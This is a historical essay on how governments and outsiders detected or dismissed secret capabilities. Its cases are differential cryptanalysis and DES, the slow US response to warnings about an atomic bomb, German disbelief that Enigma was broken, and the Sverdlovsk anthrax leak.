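The unexplained S-boxes and the silence were equally consistent with a hidden weakness and a hidden strength. Only someone who already knew the attack could have told which it was by examining the S-boxes. But either one implied that the NSA knew something about ciphers that was missing from the open literature. Outsiders could have concluded this in 1977, thirteen years before anyone published the attack, though they could not have said what the agency knew.

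### Rediscovery and admission

In 1988 Bert den Boer used some of the same ideas to break a four-round version of FEAL, a cipher from the Japanese company NTT. Shamir demonstrated an attack on a shortened version of DES in 1989 without revealing how it worked. In 1990 Sean Murphy published the method in an attack on a newer version of FEAL, and Biham and Shamir's papers followed soon afterwards.

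Coppersmith confirmed the secret history in May 1994. This is usually given as the date of the official admission, although his article in IBM's journal carried a disclaimer that the opinions were his own. The NSA took much longer to describe its part. *NSA’s Role in the Development of DES* (George, 2011) covers a talk by Richard "Dickie" George, who had evaluated DES in the 1970s. Route Fifty's *NSA reveals its secret* (2011) describes the talk as the first detailed account of the agency's role. NSA's *Richard “Dickie” George*, a page marking his 2022 entry into its Hall of Honor, credits him with creating differential cryptanalysis.

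The accounts are hard to reconcile. Coppersmith presents the S-boxes as IBM's work, the Senate committee said that the NSA had "indirectly assisted" with them, and George told his audience, "We had to change the S-boxes." George also found that the surviving notes of the NSA's teams conflicted. IBM and the NSA may each have found the attack separately, but this remains uncertain because the people claiming credit are describing their own employers' work.

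| Discovery | First holder had it | Outsiders published it | Insiders admitted it | Years to rediscovery | Years to admission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public-key idea (theory only) | January 1970 | June 1976 | December 1997 | 6.4 | 27.9 |
| Practical public-key encryption | November 1973 | April 1977 | December 1997 | 3.4 | 24.1 |
| Williamson's simpler key exchange | August 1976 | November 1976 | December 1997 | 0.3 | 21.3 |
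| Differential cryptanalysis | 1974 | 1990 | May 1994 | about 16 | about 20 |

The third row uses the date of Williamson's paper, though Ellis says Williamson had the idea much earlier. The last figure would rise to 48 years if we counted only the NSA's own acknowledgement in 2022.

How soon outsiders rediscover a secret result depends on how many of them are working on the problem and how hard it is. The hard part of public-key encryption was thinking to ask for it. Once somebody had explained the question, Cocks found an answer in one evening, and the MIT group had one ten months after Diffie and Hellman's conference talk. Fewer people were looking for differential cryptanalysis, because the NSA had a near-monopoly on serious expertise in the early 1970s. DES may also have helped conceal the attack, because it drew many outsiders into the field but its designers had hardened it against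 this method. The early published attacks succeeded against another cipher, FEAL.

A secret holder's willingness to admit a discovery depends on whether it has a reason to speak. Coppersmith wanted to answer the charge that DES had a trap door, and after 1990 an explanation no longer revealed the attack. GCHQ had no accusation to answer, and for twenty years the public used public-key encryption without knowing that a government had discovered it first. Outsiders therefore can't infer much from the date they caught up about how far ahead a secret holder was, unless the holder later opens its files.

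### What secrecy gained and cost

The Americans benefited from keeping the attack secret. FEAL shows that a capable foreign company could design a cipher without knowing about the attack, and an agency that knew about it could have exploited such mistakes for years. American banks and government offices also benefited, because IBM had built the defence into DES, though its users did not know why it was there. But the secrecy also led to about 35 years of suspicion.

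The benefit of secrecy is much harder to find in GCHQ's case. The agency did not use Cocks's method when he found it, and after April 1977 any foreign government could read about RSA. The public probably lost little, since it waited less than three and a half years for a method that was still too slow for most purposes. GCHQ may have lost more, because Williamson was worried that nobody had tested his method properly, and outside mathematicians could have started doing so in 1974. George said the NSA had "benefitted greatly" from watching outsiders try to break DES.

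The closed community also missed things. Ellis acknowledged that nobody in it had anticipated a family of public-key schemes that Ralph Merkle and Hellman published, though these turned out to be weak. Digital signatures were a more serious omission. With RSA, the owner of a private key can use it to mark a document, and anyone can check the mark with the public key. Rivest, Shamir and Adleman put signatures in the title of their memo, but neither Cocks's note nor Williamson's two papers mention them. Ellis noticed the symmetry in RSA that makes signatures possible and praised it for simplifying the equipment.

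IBM's team apparently overlooked linear cryptanalysis, which Mitsuru Matsui developed in the early 1990s. The attacker looks for a combination of input and output bits whose XOR is 0 noticeably more or less than half the time, and uses that bias to recover key bits. The attack needs less text than the differential attack and works with any messages the attacker happens to obtain. IBM had a rule against such biases in single output bits of an S-box but, as far as Coppersmith could remember, no stronger rule covering combinations of output bits. The weaker rule still helped, and he thought the new attack required too much text to be practical against DES.

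His recollection covers IBM's rules, not everything the NSA knew. Howe (2004) makes this point in *IBM's original S-Boxes for DES?*, replying to another cryptographer who had said that the designers did not know about linear cryptanalysis. The protection would also be missing if somebody had known about the attack and decided not to defend against it.

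## Why did governments act slowly after being told an atomic bomb was possible?

The physicists who warned governments about atomic bombs in 1939 had only an argument that one might be possible, whereas the Wright brothers had a machine and GCHQ had a method. Albert Einstein's letter on the subject reached President Franklin Roosevelt on 11 October 1939, and Roosevelt approved a much larger effort on 9 October 1941. Nobody exploded an atomic bomb until July 1945, so if we count from a working capability, the American government's recognition lag was negative by almost four years. We therefore need to explain the two years between Einstein's letter and Roosevelt's approval. Very little of that delay came from secrecy, since newspapers were discussing uranium bombs by the spring of 1939.

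### Szilard's patent

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled from the Nazis to England, thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Neutrons, which are found in the nuclei of atoms, can easily enter other nuclei because they have no electric charge and so aren't repelled. If some element gave off two neutrons each time it absorbed one, two would become four, four would become eight, and the reaction would release enormous energy. Szilard applied for a patent in June 1934 to gain some control over the idea. According to Weart's *Scientists with a secret*, Szilard warned the British government of explosives "very many thousand times more powerful than ordinary bombs".

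The War Office let Leo Szilard explain his idea at its Woolwich research department on 27 September 1935. Eleven days later, Coombes (1935) replied for the War Office that there appeared to be "no reason to keep the specification secret". But the Admiralty agreed to hold the patent in secret early in 1936.

The War Office deserves less blame than one might think from Nuclear Weapon Archive's description of Szilard as the legally recognised inventor of the atomic bomb. He did not know of any element that would behave as he needed. In his main example, carbon and beryllium passed neutrons back and forth, and the process depended on a hypothetical particle made of two neutrons. After several years of looking he gave up, and on 21 December 1938 he wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent. That month in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered that neutrons can split uranium. Szilard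 cancelled his withdrawal by telegram in January.

### The first attempt at secrecy

When a uranium nucleus splits, in a process called fission, it releases a great deal of energy. Szilard, by then in America, realised at once that the fragments should also release neutrons. He asked Isidor Rabi, a physicist at Columbia University, to persuade Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist there, to keep quiet about this. Fermi answered "Nuts!" In *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard recalls that Fermi thought a chain reaction was a remote possibility, perhaps 10 per cent, and that Rabi replied that 10 per cent is not remote if we may die of it. Szilard thought that he and Fermi were both trying to be cautious, Fermi by playing down the danger and Szilard by assuming the worst and preparing for it.

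On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris, who was likely to test whether fission releases neutrons. Szilard suggested that physicists might have to stop publishing on the subject, and said that a cable might follow. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot without mentioning secrecy. Weeks passed without a cable, and in March Joliot's group reported that fission does release neutrons. Szilard had just found the same thing in an experiment that took one afternoon, using a gram of radium he had rented with a borrowed $2,000.

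He still hoped to hold back a more important fact, the number of neutrons each fission releases. On 31 March his friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris to propose that physicists submit their papers to journals as usual, to establish who was first, but delay printing. The Columbia physicists, a rival group in Washington, the editor of the main American physics journal and two prominent British physicists were willing to cooperate. Joliot cabled back: "my opinion is to publish now".

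In Weart's reconstruction, the French had several reasons for rejecting the secrecy pact. They thought a bomb was many years away and nuclear power was closer, and they needed credit for their discoveries to raise money for it. A misleading American press release made them think the secret was already out. They also doubted that every laboratory would keep such an unusual pact, especially one that seemed to come from two refugees on the fringes of Columbia. A letter from Fermi or the Danish physicist Niels Bohr might have been more persuasive.

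On 22 April 1939 *Nature* printed the French estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) describes how two governments reacted within a week. On 26 April a British minister asked the Treasury and the Foreign Office to obtain all the Belgian uranium they could, and on 29 April a conference called by the German education ministry decided to collect all the uranium in Germany. Buying ore was cheap and committed nobody to building anything. British interest then faded, and by September Henry Tizard, the government's chief scientific adviser, felt that nobody could make a bomb.

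### Einstein's letter and the first $6,000

The US Navy heard about fission before Roosevelt did. After Fermi briefed its officers in March 1939, the Navy offered $1,500 to the Carnegie Institution in Washington, which did the research but declined the money. Szilard, however, remembered that nothing came of the briefing. When Szilard himself asked the Navy for support in July, its adviser replied that there was almost no way to fund such work.

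By then Szilard had calculated that a chain reaction might work in ordinary uranium if he surrounded it with graphite, a form of carbon, to slow the neutrons. He and another Hungarian physicist, Eugene Wigner, worried that Germany would buy uranium from the Belgian Congo. They drove to Long Island to see Einstein, who knew the Belgian queen but had not heard of a chain reaction. Alexander Sachs, an economist with access to the White House, then advised them to approach the President instead, and Einstein signed a letter to Roosevelt that Szilard had drafted.

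The letter, dated 2 August, said that a single bomb carried by boat might destroy a whole port, though such bombs might be too heavy for aircraft. It asked for an official contact between the government and the physicists, but not for government funding. Sachs delivered it 70 days later. The US Department of Energy attributes the delay to Roosevelt's preoccupation with Europe, while Badash and colleagues say Sachs was waiting for a good moment, since war had broken out in September.

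Roosevelt acted quickly on Einstein's letter. He set up an Advisory Committee on Uranium under Lyman Briggs, the director of the National Bureau of Standards, which met on 21 October 1939. Szilard said he needed about $2,000 for graphite, and perhaps $6,000 in all. The Army's representative, a colonel, replied at length that it usually took two wars to find out whether a new weapon was any good, and that morale wins wars anyway. When Wigner said that in that case the Army's budget could perhaps be cut, the colonel told them they could have the money.

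The committee's report of 1 November named a bomb as one possibility. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official history published in 1945, notes that Briggs reported on 20 February 1940 that the $6,000 had been transferred. Szilard wrote that between the end of June 1939 and the spring of 1940 nobody in the United States ran any experiments aimed at a chain reaction in natural uranium. Officials were only partly to blame, because Fermi saw no hurry and was working on cosmic rays.

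### From tons to kilograms

Natural uranium is a mixture of two isotopes, forms of the same element with different weights. Only 0.7 per cent of it is uranium-235, which splits readily. The rest is uranium-238, which absorbs too many neutrons for a chain reaction to continue unless something slows the neutrons first. But a bomb that relied on slow neutrons would be little better than an ordinary one. *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940* explains that the reaction would take at least a ten-thousandth of a second to build up, and by then the heat would have burst the bomb and let the neutrons escape. The graphite experiments that Szilard wanted Washington to support could therefore lead to a reactor, but not directly to a bomb.

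Physicists had discussed using pure uranium-235, which would not need slow neutrons. At a meeting in April 1939, Wendell Furry of Harvard agreed that a mass of it a yard across would tear a large hole in the landscape. A ball that size would weigh about seven and a half tonnes. Bohr thought separating enough uranium-235 for a bomb would take "the entire efforts of a country".

Rudolf Peierls, a German-born physicist at Birmingham, published a formula for the critical mass, the smallest amount that can sustain a chain reaction, later that year. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*, he did not put any numbers into it. Around February 1940 Otto Frisch, who had helped to explain fission and was now also at Birmingham, asked him what would happen in a lump of pure uranium-235. They worked it out roughly as follows:

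1. A neutron travels about 2.6 centimetres through the metal before it splits a nucleus.
2. In a small ball too many neutrons escape through the surface. Gains and losses balance when the radius is 0.8 times that distance, or 2.1 centimetres.
3. A ball of that radius weighs about 600 grams, so a bomb might need about a kilogram.

Frisch and Peierls estimated that a five-kilogram bomb would be as powerful as several thousand tons of dynamite. Its neutrons would multiply by about 2.7 every four billionths of a second, fast enough to release much of the energy before the metal flew apart.

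Frisch and Peierls's estimate of the critical mass was about eighty times lower than the modern figure, which is around 50 kilograms for a bare sphere of uranium-235. *Revisiting the Frisch–Peierls Memorandum* (2024) calls their estimate "far too low" but the analysis "fundamentally sound". Nobody had yet measured how readily fast neutrons split uranium-235, and their guess was too high. Their radius was about four times too small, which helped make the mass so low because mass grows with the cube of the radius.

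The correction makes a bomb slower to produce but still feasible. Frisch and Peierls thought that a plant with 100,000 separating tubes could produce 100 grams a day. At that rate, one kilogram would take ten days and 50 kilograms would take well over a year, though a larger plant could shorten that. Furry's seven and a half tonnes would take about 205 years.

In a second part of the memorandum, meant for non-physicists, Frisch and Peierls wrote that Germany might already be working on the weapon, that no shelter would protect against it, and that the best reply was to have one too. They said the critical size was the only uncertainty, and that separating a small amount of uranium would settle it.

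### The British report reaches Roosevelt

Britain set up the MAUD Committee in the spring of 1940 to investigate. Its members began with "more skepticism than belief", according to the *MAUD report* of July 1941. They concluded that a bomb containing about 25 pounds of active material would work and would have the force of 1,800 tons of TNT. They reached this conclusion about sixteen months after the memorandum, so even a persuasive calculation did not quickly lead to official belief.

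The British also sent their papers to Washington, but the Nuclear Museum reports that the American physicists did not see the memorandum. *S 1 Executive Committee*, an encyclopaedia article, says that Briggs had locked the British papers in a safe. Mark Oliphant, who had brought Peierls to Birmingham, went to the United States in August 1941 and raised the matter in person. At Berkeley he discussed the report with the physicist Ernest Lawrence in front of Robert Oppenheimer, not realising that Oppenheimer knew nothing about the project. He then urged other leading scientists to act, including James Conant, a senior official in war research.

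Briggs's decision to keep the papers in his safe caused less of the delay than the story suggests. Vannevar Bush, who ran American war research, had received a draft of the MAUD report by another route in July, so the people in charge knew the British view before Oliphant arrived. But Briggs had kept the papers from physicists who could have checked the argument and pressed for action a year earlier, and Oliphant's visit helped to make up for that. In September Conant told colleagues that he had wanted to shelve the uranium project for the rest of the war. He changed his mind because they were now offering "plans for making a definite, highly effective weapon" (quoted in Nuclear Museum, *Moving Forward*, 2014).

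The official British report reached Conant on 3 October. Six days later Bush explained its conclusions to Roosevelt, who agreed to expand and reorganise the work, pay for it from a special source and share information fully with Britain. Roosevelt was approving a serious attempt to find out whether a bomb could be built; the decision to build production plants came later. He acted before American scientists had finished their own review. In May, a National Academy of Sciences committee had put radioactive materials first on its list of military uses (Compton, *Report of the Uranium Committee*). The National Academy of Sciences (1941) did not say until November that explosive fission might dominate warfare within a few years.

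Einstein's fame was enough to get a committee appointed within ten days of his letter's delivery. But he was vouching for other people's physics, and none of them could say how much uranium a bomb needed or whether anyone could finish one during the war. Frisch and Peierls estimated the amount and proposed a way to produce the material and a test that could prove them wrong, so a committee could check their claims. Reputation still mattered, though, and *The Manhattan Project* attributes the effect in Washington both to the specific British plans and to the standing of the scientists behind them.

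### Voluntary secrecy and what Flyorov noticed

Szilard had kept trying to restrict publication. In February 1940 he asked a journal to hold back his own paper on a graphite reactor. That spring Fermi and Herbert Anderson found that graphite absorbs very few neutrons, and Szilard suggested keeping their measurement secret. Fermi lost his temper, but gave way when the head of his department asked him. German physicists later measured graphite's absorption themselves, got the wrong answer and switched to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Weart thinks publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. The secrecy also hurt the Allies, since the British too regarded carbon as an unlikely choice.

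In May, Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper predicting that a reactor would turn uranium-238 into a new element that could also undergo fission. The element was plutonium, later used in the Nagasaki bomb. Turner agreed to delay publication, but on 15 June two Berkeley physicists who had missed the connection with fission published the first step of the process. British scientists were among those who protested the publication.

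Gregory Breit, a physicist at Wisconsin, had just found a way to keep sensitive fission research out of print. Acting on his own initiative through a committee of the National Research Council, he wrote to journal editors asking them to send him papers on fission before printing them. Within weeks he had stopped the publication of sensitive work across the United States. The government had no part in this; in April an admiral had told the physicists to censor themselves if they thought it necessary. Breit succeeded where Szilard had failed partly because he worked through the editors, so he didn't need a promise from every rival, and because he offered authors eventual publication with the original date. France was also collapsing as he wrote, and Lawrence told him that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier.

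Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist who had helped discover in 1940 that uranium can split spontaneously, was serving as a lieutenant in 1942 when he came across recent foreign journals. According to Scientific Russia, he noticed that articles on nuclear subjects had disappeared from them. He concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin to urge the Soviet Union to build one.

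Flyorov was right, though the evidence was weaker than it looks in hindsight. Smyth mentions that so many American physicists went into war work that Breit's committee soon had almost nothing to review. Fission papers would therefore have become scarce even without censorship, and a physicist who stopped publishing might have been working on radar. Flyorov could infer more than most readers because he knew the field and could tell which obvious next results were missing. Even so, the silence could show only that Western scientists or governments took the subject seriously, not that they had a bomb or knew how to make one, and in 1942 they did not. Outsiders could infer about as little from the unexplained tables in the DES cipher.

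The letter's effect is also hard to judge. Soviet spies had been reporting on British and American atomic research since 1941, but Lavrenti Beria, the secret-police chief, suspected a trick to lure his country into a costly dead end, according to History Today's *Radioactive Leak*. The Wilson Center attributes the small programme that Stalin began in late 1942 or early 1943 to both pressure from scientists and the spy reports. The programme remained small for some time, and in a later letter to Beria, its scientific head, Kurchatov, still called the situation "completely unsatisfactory".

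### How good is the officials' defence?

Officials could fairly say that the best physicists disagreed. Bohr, Fermi and Joliot all doubted in 1939 that a bomb was near, and they were right about a bomb made of natural uranium. Smyth records that in August 1940 the head of the Columbia group still described the chain reaction as "not definitely proven", though he thought it was even further from being disproven. Scientists were scarce, and other projects had a better claim on them, including radar, which already worked. A government that spent heavily in 1939 could easily have funded the wrong thing.

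| Information | Official response | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| French neutron count, 22 April 1939 | Britain and Germany try to secure uranium, 26 and 29 April | 4 and 7 days |
| Einstein's letter delivered, 11 October 1939 | Uranium Committee meets, 21 October | 10 days |
| The same letter | Transfer of $6,000 reported, 20 February 1940 | 132 days |
| Frisch and Peierls's memorandum, March 1940 | MAUD report, July 1941 | about 16 months |
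| Draft MAUD report reaches Bush, mid-July 1941 | Roosevelt approves expansion, 9 October 1941 | about 12 weeks |

The uncertainty justifies the sixteen months in the fourth row much better than the 132 days in the third. Einstein's letter did not justify building a separation plant, but doubt about whether graphite absorbed too many neutrons was a reason to buy the graphite and measure it. The physicists had asked for roughly the price of a few cars. By November 1941 the government had approved about $300,000 for sixteen uranium projects, while a single radar laboratory had a budget of several million dollars.

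Some of the caution was political. On 15 June 1940 Briggs convened an advisory group that included Szilard, Fermi and Wigner, and by Szilard's account told them at the start that it would be dissolved when the meeting ended. They were discussing spending about half a million dollars. If the work failed, Congress might investigate, and it would be awkward to have spent the money on the advice of people who were not long-standing American citizens. The Army's Board of Ordnance had similarly worried about Congress after Langley's crashes. Wigner meanwhile wrote Briggs a very polite letter, offering to work for the government on any defence matter except uranium. Columbia got a contract for $40,000 in November.

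## Why do institutions explain away evidence of a capability?

German naval officers in the Second World War and Western scientists who studied a Soviet epidemic in the 1980s had evidence of capabilities that were already in use, unlike the atomic bomb when officials heard about it in 1939. For years, both groups attributed the evidence to other causes. The officers did not accept that the Allies were reading their ciphers. The scientists doubted that anthrax had escaped from a Soviet military laboratory, although American intelligence agencies had concluded within a year of the outbreak that it had.

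### What the Germans learned in 1939

Enigma was the German armed forces' main cipher machine. Each keystroke sent a current through a plugboard, which swapped letters in pairs, and through rotors that turned as the operator typed, so the substitution kept changing. In late 1932 Polish mathematicians worked out the wiring of the rotors, with some help from documents supplied by a spy. Ratcliff's *Delusions of Intelligence* describes how the Poles linked copies of the rotors into machines called bombes, which checked possible settings far faster than people could. As war approached, they gave their methods to the British and French. British codebreakers at Bletchley Park were reading the German air force's general key by early 1940 and first broke the navy's in August 1941.

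The Germans had evidence of the Polish success by October 1939. *Der Fall WICHER*, a formerly secret NSA history by Meyer, reports that they captured a group of Polish codebreakers who were carrying decrypted German messages. Other captured papers showed that the Polish cipher bureau had paid two mathematics students unusually well. But Captain Kempe, the army officer who received the decrypts, was on bad terms with Wilhelm Fenner, a senior cryptanalyst at the armed forces high command. Kempe kept the papers and told Fenner only that they showed the Poles had broken Enigma. Fenner never saw them, and even after the war he would not state the Polish success as a fact.

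German analysts then re-examined the machine and found a real weakness. Operators chose a new rotor setting for each message and enciphered it twice at the start, so an interceptor knew that certain pairs of letters stood for the same letter. The analysts doubted that the Poles had exploited this, because it would have taken a special deciphering machine or a very long operation with punched cards. The Poles had built such machines. The Germans stopped worrying after they changed the procedure in early 1940 and increased the number of plugboard pairs from six to ten.

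The matter came up again in 1943 and 1944, when two Polish officers in a Hamburg prison camp volunteered that their bureau had read Enigma for several years before the war. Meyer writes that the German who questioned them "did not bother to get details of the Polish method". His colleagues accepted that the Poles had read some messages years earlier, but they saw no current threat and dropped the subject.

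### The navy's inquiries

After the British sank the battleship *Bismarck* in May 1941, the Germans blamed loose talk and secret agents, according to *Misplaced trust in signal security* (Times Higher Education, 2007). *The German Navy Evaluates Its Cryptographic Security, October 1941* (Mulligan, 1985) recounts that German naval officers evaluated their cipher security that October and found no problems.

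A more serious alarm came in early 1943. Bletchley Park had lost access to the U-boats' messages in February 1942, when the German navy added a fourth rotor, and had regained it in December. In January the U-boats searched the North Atlantic routes to Britain for two and a half weeks without finding a convoy. German codebreakers were also reading some Allied messages, including good estimates of where the U-boats were. One estimate in April put twenty submarines in an area that contained eighteen.

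Admiral Karl Dönitz, who commanded the U-boats, asked the head of naval communications, Vice-Admiral Erhard Maertens, to investigate. According to the military history site Weapons and Warfare, Maertens thought that at worst the Allies had captured some key settings and read a few messages. He accepted the Allies' own statement, in their reports, that their information came from direction finding, which locates a radio transmitter by taking bearings on it from several places. Papers from a French Resistance radio station also showed that agents were reporting when U-boats left port. Finally, the British had only vague information about two groups of U-boats, and Maertens thought that decrypted messages would have made it exact.

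He was also lucky that on 2 February the Germans had recovered a new type of radar from a British bomber shot down at Rotterdam. It used a wavelength of 9.7 centimetres, which the U-boats' warning receivers could not detect, so an aircraft could surprise a U-boat on the surface. Dönitz wrote in his war diary that radar explained everything except "two or three doubtful cases". On 27 April he recorded a case that direction finding could not explain, because the Allies had suspected U-boats in an area where none had used a radio for days. He dismissed Maertens soon afterwards, for wider reasons, and replaced him with Maertens's chief of staff, Ludwig Stummel, who was just as confident in Enigma.

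In August 1943 an agent in the US Navy Department reported that the Americans were reading the U-boats' orders as they were sent out. German military intelligence considered him its best source in Washington. The naval staff called the report "very improbable" in its diary but ordered another careful check. Meyer says the navy left the question unresolved and preferred to blame radar and treason.

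The worst alarm came in March 1944. *German Fears of the Compromise of Their Naval Cipher*, written by US Navy codebreakers, describes how the Allies used decrypts to sink two supply ships, the *Charlotte Schliemann* and the *Brake*, a month apart in a remote part of the Indian Ocean. A U-boat commander who had seen the *Brake* sink radioed, "Presumably provisionings have been systematically compromised." Within 48 hours the German navy was sending out emergency cipher settings based on crew members' names and service numbers. These would have stopped an enemy who had captured the keys, but not one who could work them out. An exhaustive investigation apparently concluded that the Allies could have found the ships by direction finding and analysis of radio traffic alone.

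That year the navy finally told a young lieutenant named Frowein to study Enigma's security. Within a few months he showed that a codebreaker who could guess 50 letters of a message could recover the key. The navy decorated him and ordered rotor changes, but the order came too late.

Meyer thinks many Germans were more suspicious than their senior officers admitted after the war. In late 1942 the air force's chief signals officer banned sending operational orders by radio because he did not trust Enigma. By 1944 army analysts were writing about attacks that used extensive cryptanalytic machinery. Stummel gave individual U-boats their own keys, mainly to limit the damage from a capture. He had the wrong threat in mind, but the measure also worked well against codebreakers. Weapons and Warfare reports that Bletchley Park solved only three of these keys, each for a brief period.

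### Cover stories and thirty years of silence

The Allies worked hard to keep the innocent explanations believable. Ratcliff writes that they often attributed decrypts to an imaginary agent in German headquarters, code-named "Boniface". Commanders could act on a decrypt only if they had a second source to explain what they knew, such as a prisoner's statement or a direction-finding fix. Before attacking a U-boat, the Allies usually sent an aircraft to "discover" it.

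The Allies sometimes accidentally revealed what they had learned from decrypts. In March 1944 German codebreakers read an American estimate of U-843's position, which the Americans had taken from a decrypted German message. U-boat headquarters asked the commander whether anyone had seen him, and he could recall no sighting that would explain the estimate. But he had sent a radio message on 24 March, so direction finding could explain this estimate too.

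The British did not admit the break until 1974. When a Polish book described the prewar success in 1967, former German officers dismissed it as "wishful thinking", and historians did not follow it up. In 1970 Heinz Bonatz, former head of the German navy's codebreaking service, argued that the Allies would never have kept quiet about such a success. The German veterans changed their minds in 1974, about 41 years after the Polish break, when *The Ultra Secret* appeared with the approval of a senior wartime commander. The German naval historian Rohwer (1979) listed one of his own essays and Dönitz's memoirs among the works that now needed correcting.

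### The anthrax outbreak at Sverdlovsk

In April and May 1979, more than sixty people died of anthrax in Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city of 1.2 million. Anthrax is a bacterial disease that mainly affects grazing animals. People can catch it through the skin, by eating infected meat or, most dangerously, by inhaling spores. Soviet officials blamed infected meat. But the city also had a military microbiology facility, Compound 19. The Soviet Union had signed the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which bans biological weapons but allows research on defences.

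The first public report came that October in a Russian émigré newspaper in Frankfurt. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) collects the declassified American documents. On 15 October 1979 the CIA considered a weapons accident only one possible explanation. Analysts then re-examined satellite pictures and intercepted signals from the spring and found evidence of roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19 and a visit by the defence minister. *Intelligence Community Assessment of Disease Outbreak in Sverdlovsk* (Weapon and Space Systems Intelligence Committee, March 1980) attributed the outbreak to an accident at the facility and reported a "high probability" that the facility still had an active weapons programme. The State Department accepted that the accident involved weapons stocks but thought the evidence of current production inadequate.

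The agencies were right about the accident but got some details wrong. A CIA memorandum said that the Soviets had relied almost entirely on soldiers to deal with the outbreak, but investigators later found that civilians had run the medical response. The analysts also thought that inhaled anthrax killed within days. People had kept dying for nearly two months, so the analysts supposed that inhaled spores had killed the first victims and infected meat had killed the later ones.

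The CIA showed its evidence to Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had long supported a ban on biological weapons. He noticed no sign of the intestinal anthrax that infected meat should have caused. This made him doubt the agencies' sources, which were mostly second-hand reports from Soviet doctors. An American professor who had been living in Sverdlovsk that April had also noticed nothing unusual.

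Meselson repeatedly asked the Soviet government to let outsiders investigate. Soviet officials invited him to Moscow in 1986, and in 1988 two physicians who had worked on the outbreak came to the United States to present their account. They described 96 cases, 79 of them intestinal and 17 of the skin, and 64 deaths. Meselson called the meat explanation "completely plausible and consistent" with what scientists knew about anthrax, and in 1989 he told a Senate hearing that the evidence supported it. The CIA was scornful. Part of the Soviet explanation for why most of the victims were men was that the head of the household always got the largest portion of meat.

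Vladimir Pasechnik, who had directed a Leningrad institute in the secret weapons programme, defected to Britain in October 1989 and gave Western governments a detailed insider's account. Boris Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk in 1979, privately admitted the accident to President George Bush in February 1992. That May he said publicly that the KGB had admitted "our military development was the cause". When the interviewer asked why he had kept silent for so long, he replied that nobody had asked him. The chairman of Yeltsin's disarmament committee then expressed doubt, and a Russian general was still denying the accident in 1998.

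### How Meselson's team reconstructed the wind

Meselson finally got into the city in June 1992. The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so his team had to piece the cases together from other sources. Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994), in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, used a government list of 68 dead whose families were due compensation, along with gravestones, autopsy notes, hospital lists and interviews with relatives. They tabulated 66 deaths and 11 survivors, and then worked out where the infection had come from:

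1. They had home and work addresses for 66 of the 77 patients, and mapped where each had probably been in the daytime in the first week of April. Fifty-seven were in a strip about four kilometres long that ran south from Compound 19. Three of the others lived in it.
2. Five patients who lived and worked elsewhere had attended army reserve classes inside the strip. The classes began on the morning of Monday 2 April, so these men could not have caught the disease there any earlier.
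3. The first patient fell ill on 4 April. Airport records showed that between the start of the classes and that date the wind blew along the strip only on 2 April. It seldom did so again that month.
4. Farther along the same line, livestock died of anthrax in six villages, the most distant about 50 kilometres away.

The team concluded that spores had escaped from Compound 19 on 2 April. "This is definitive proof," Meselson said, according to The Moscow Times' *Anthrax Probe Points to Military Lab*.

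The length of the outbreak had misled both sides. The usual estimate that inhaled anthrax takes two to six days to develop came from very few human cases. Monkey experiments since the 1950s had shown that spores can survive in the lungs for weeks, and that illness can start up to about 90 days after exposure. In Sverdlovsk the most common delay was 9 or 10 days, and the longest in a fatal case was 43 days. A single release could therefore explain the whole epidemic without the infected meat the agencies had proposed, which Meselson had correctly said was missing.

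The study did not settle what Compound 19 had been doing. About 2 per cent of the workers in a pipe factory 2.8 kilometres downwind had caught anthrax. If half of all people die after inhaling 8,000 spores, and susceptibility varies as widely as it did in one large monkey experiment, nine spores are enough to kill 2 per cent. That implies a release of about four billion spores, which weigh a few milligrams. Other assumptions gave a release 150 times larger, or nearly a gram. Such amounts could have come from defensive research, but American weapons experts thought the release must have involved pounds of spores. Kanatjan Alibekov, a former deputy head of the Soviet programme, later told PBS Frontline that workers had forgotten to replace an exhaust filter. He also said that Compound 19 produced anthrax on an industrial scale.

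### Four audiences, four lags

| Audience and what it accepted | Credible evidence arrives | Acceptance | Belief lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| German army cryptanalysts: the Poles had read Enigma before the war | October 1939 | 1943–44 | about 4 years |
| German naval officers: the Allies had read Enigma during the war | August 1943 | 1974 | about 31 years |
| US intelligence agencies: anthrax escaped from Compound 19 | October 1979 | March 1980 | 5 months |
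| Meselson: anthrax escaped from Compound 19 | 1980 | 1992–94 | 12 to 14 years |

Stubbornness explains only part of the 31 years, because the German navy ceased to exist in 1945 and its former officers had little new evidence until the 1970s. Meselson took so long largely because he lacked access to the evidence in Sverdlovsk. He changed his mind quickly once he could examine it. *New Evidence on the 1979 Soviet Anthrax Epidemic* (Meselson, 1993) reported in April 1993 that the victims had inhaled the spores. The table therefore shows how long each audience took to change its mind, but not how well it reasoned.

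### What caused the disbelief?

In *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), the American historian Roberta Wohlstetter explained why the United States failed to anticipate the Japanese attack of 1941. She called the clues to the real danger "signals" and the mass of irrelevant or misleading information around them "noise". The signals look obvious afterwards only because the reader knows which clues mattered.

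Her account fits the U-boat war well. The American codebreakers examined 48 major meetings of U-boats at sea between September 1943 and March 1944 and found that the crews had reported Allied forces at 21 of them. A suspicious officer might have seen a leak in that record, but heavy patrols could also explain it. The innocent explanations were partly true, since radar and direction finding were helping to sink U-boats. At Sverdlovsk, the length of the epidemic and the deaths of livestock made infected meat look like a more likely cause. But noise cannot explain the German reaction in 1939, when the army held decrypts of its own messages.

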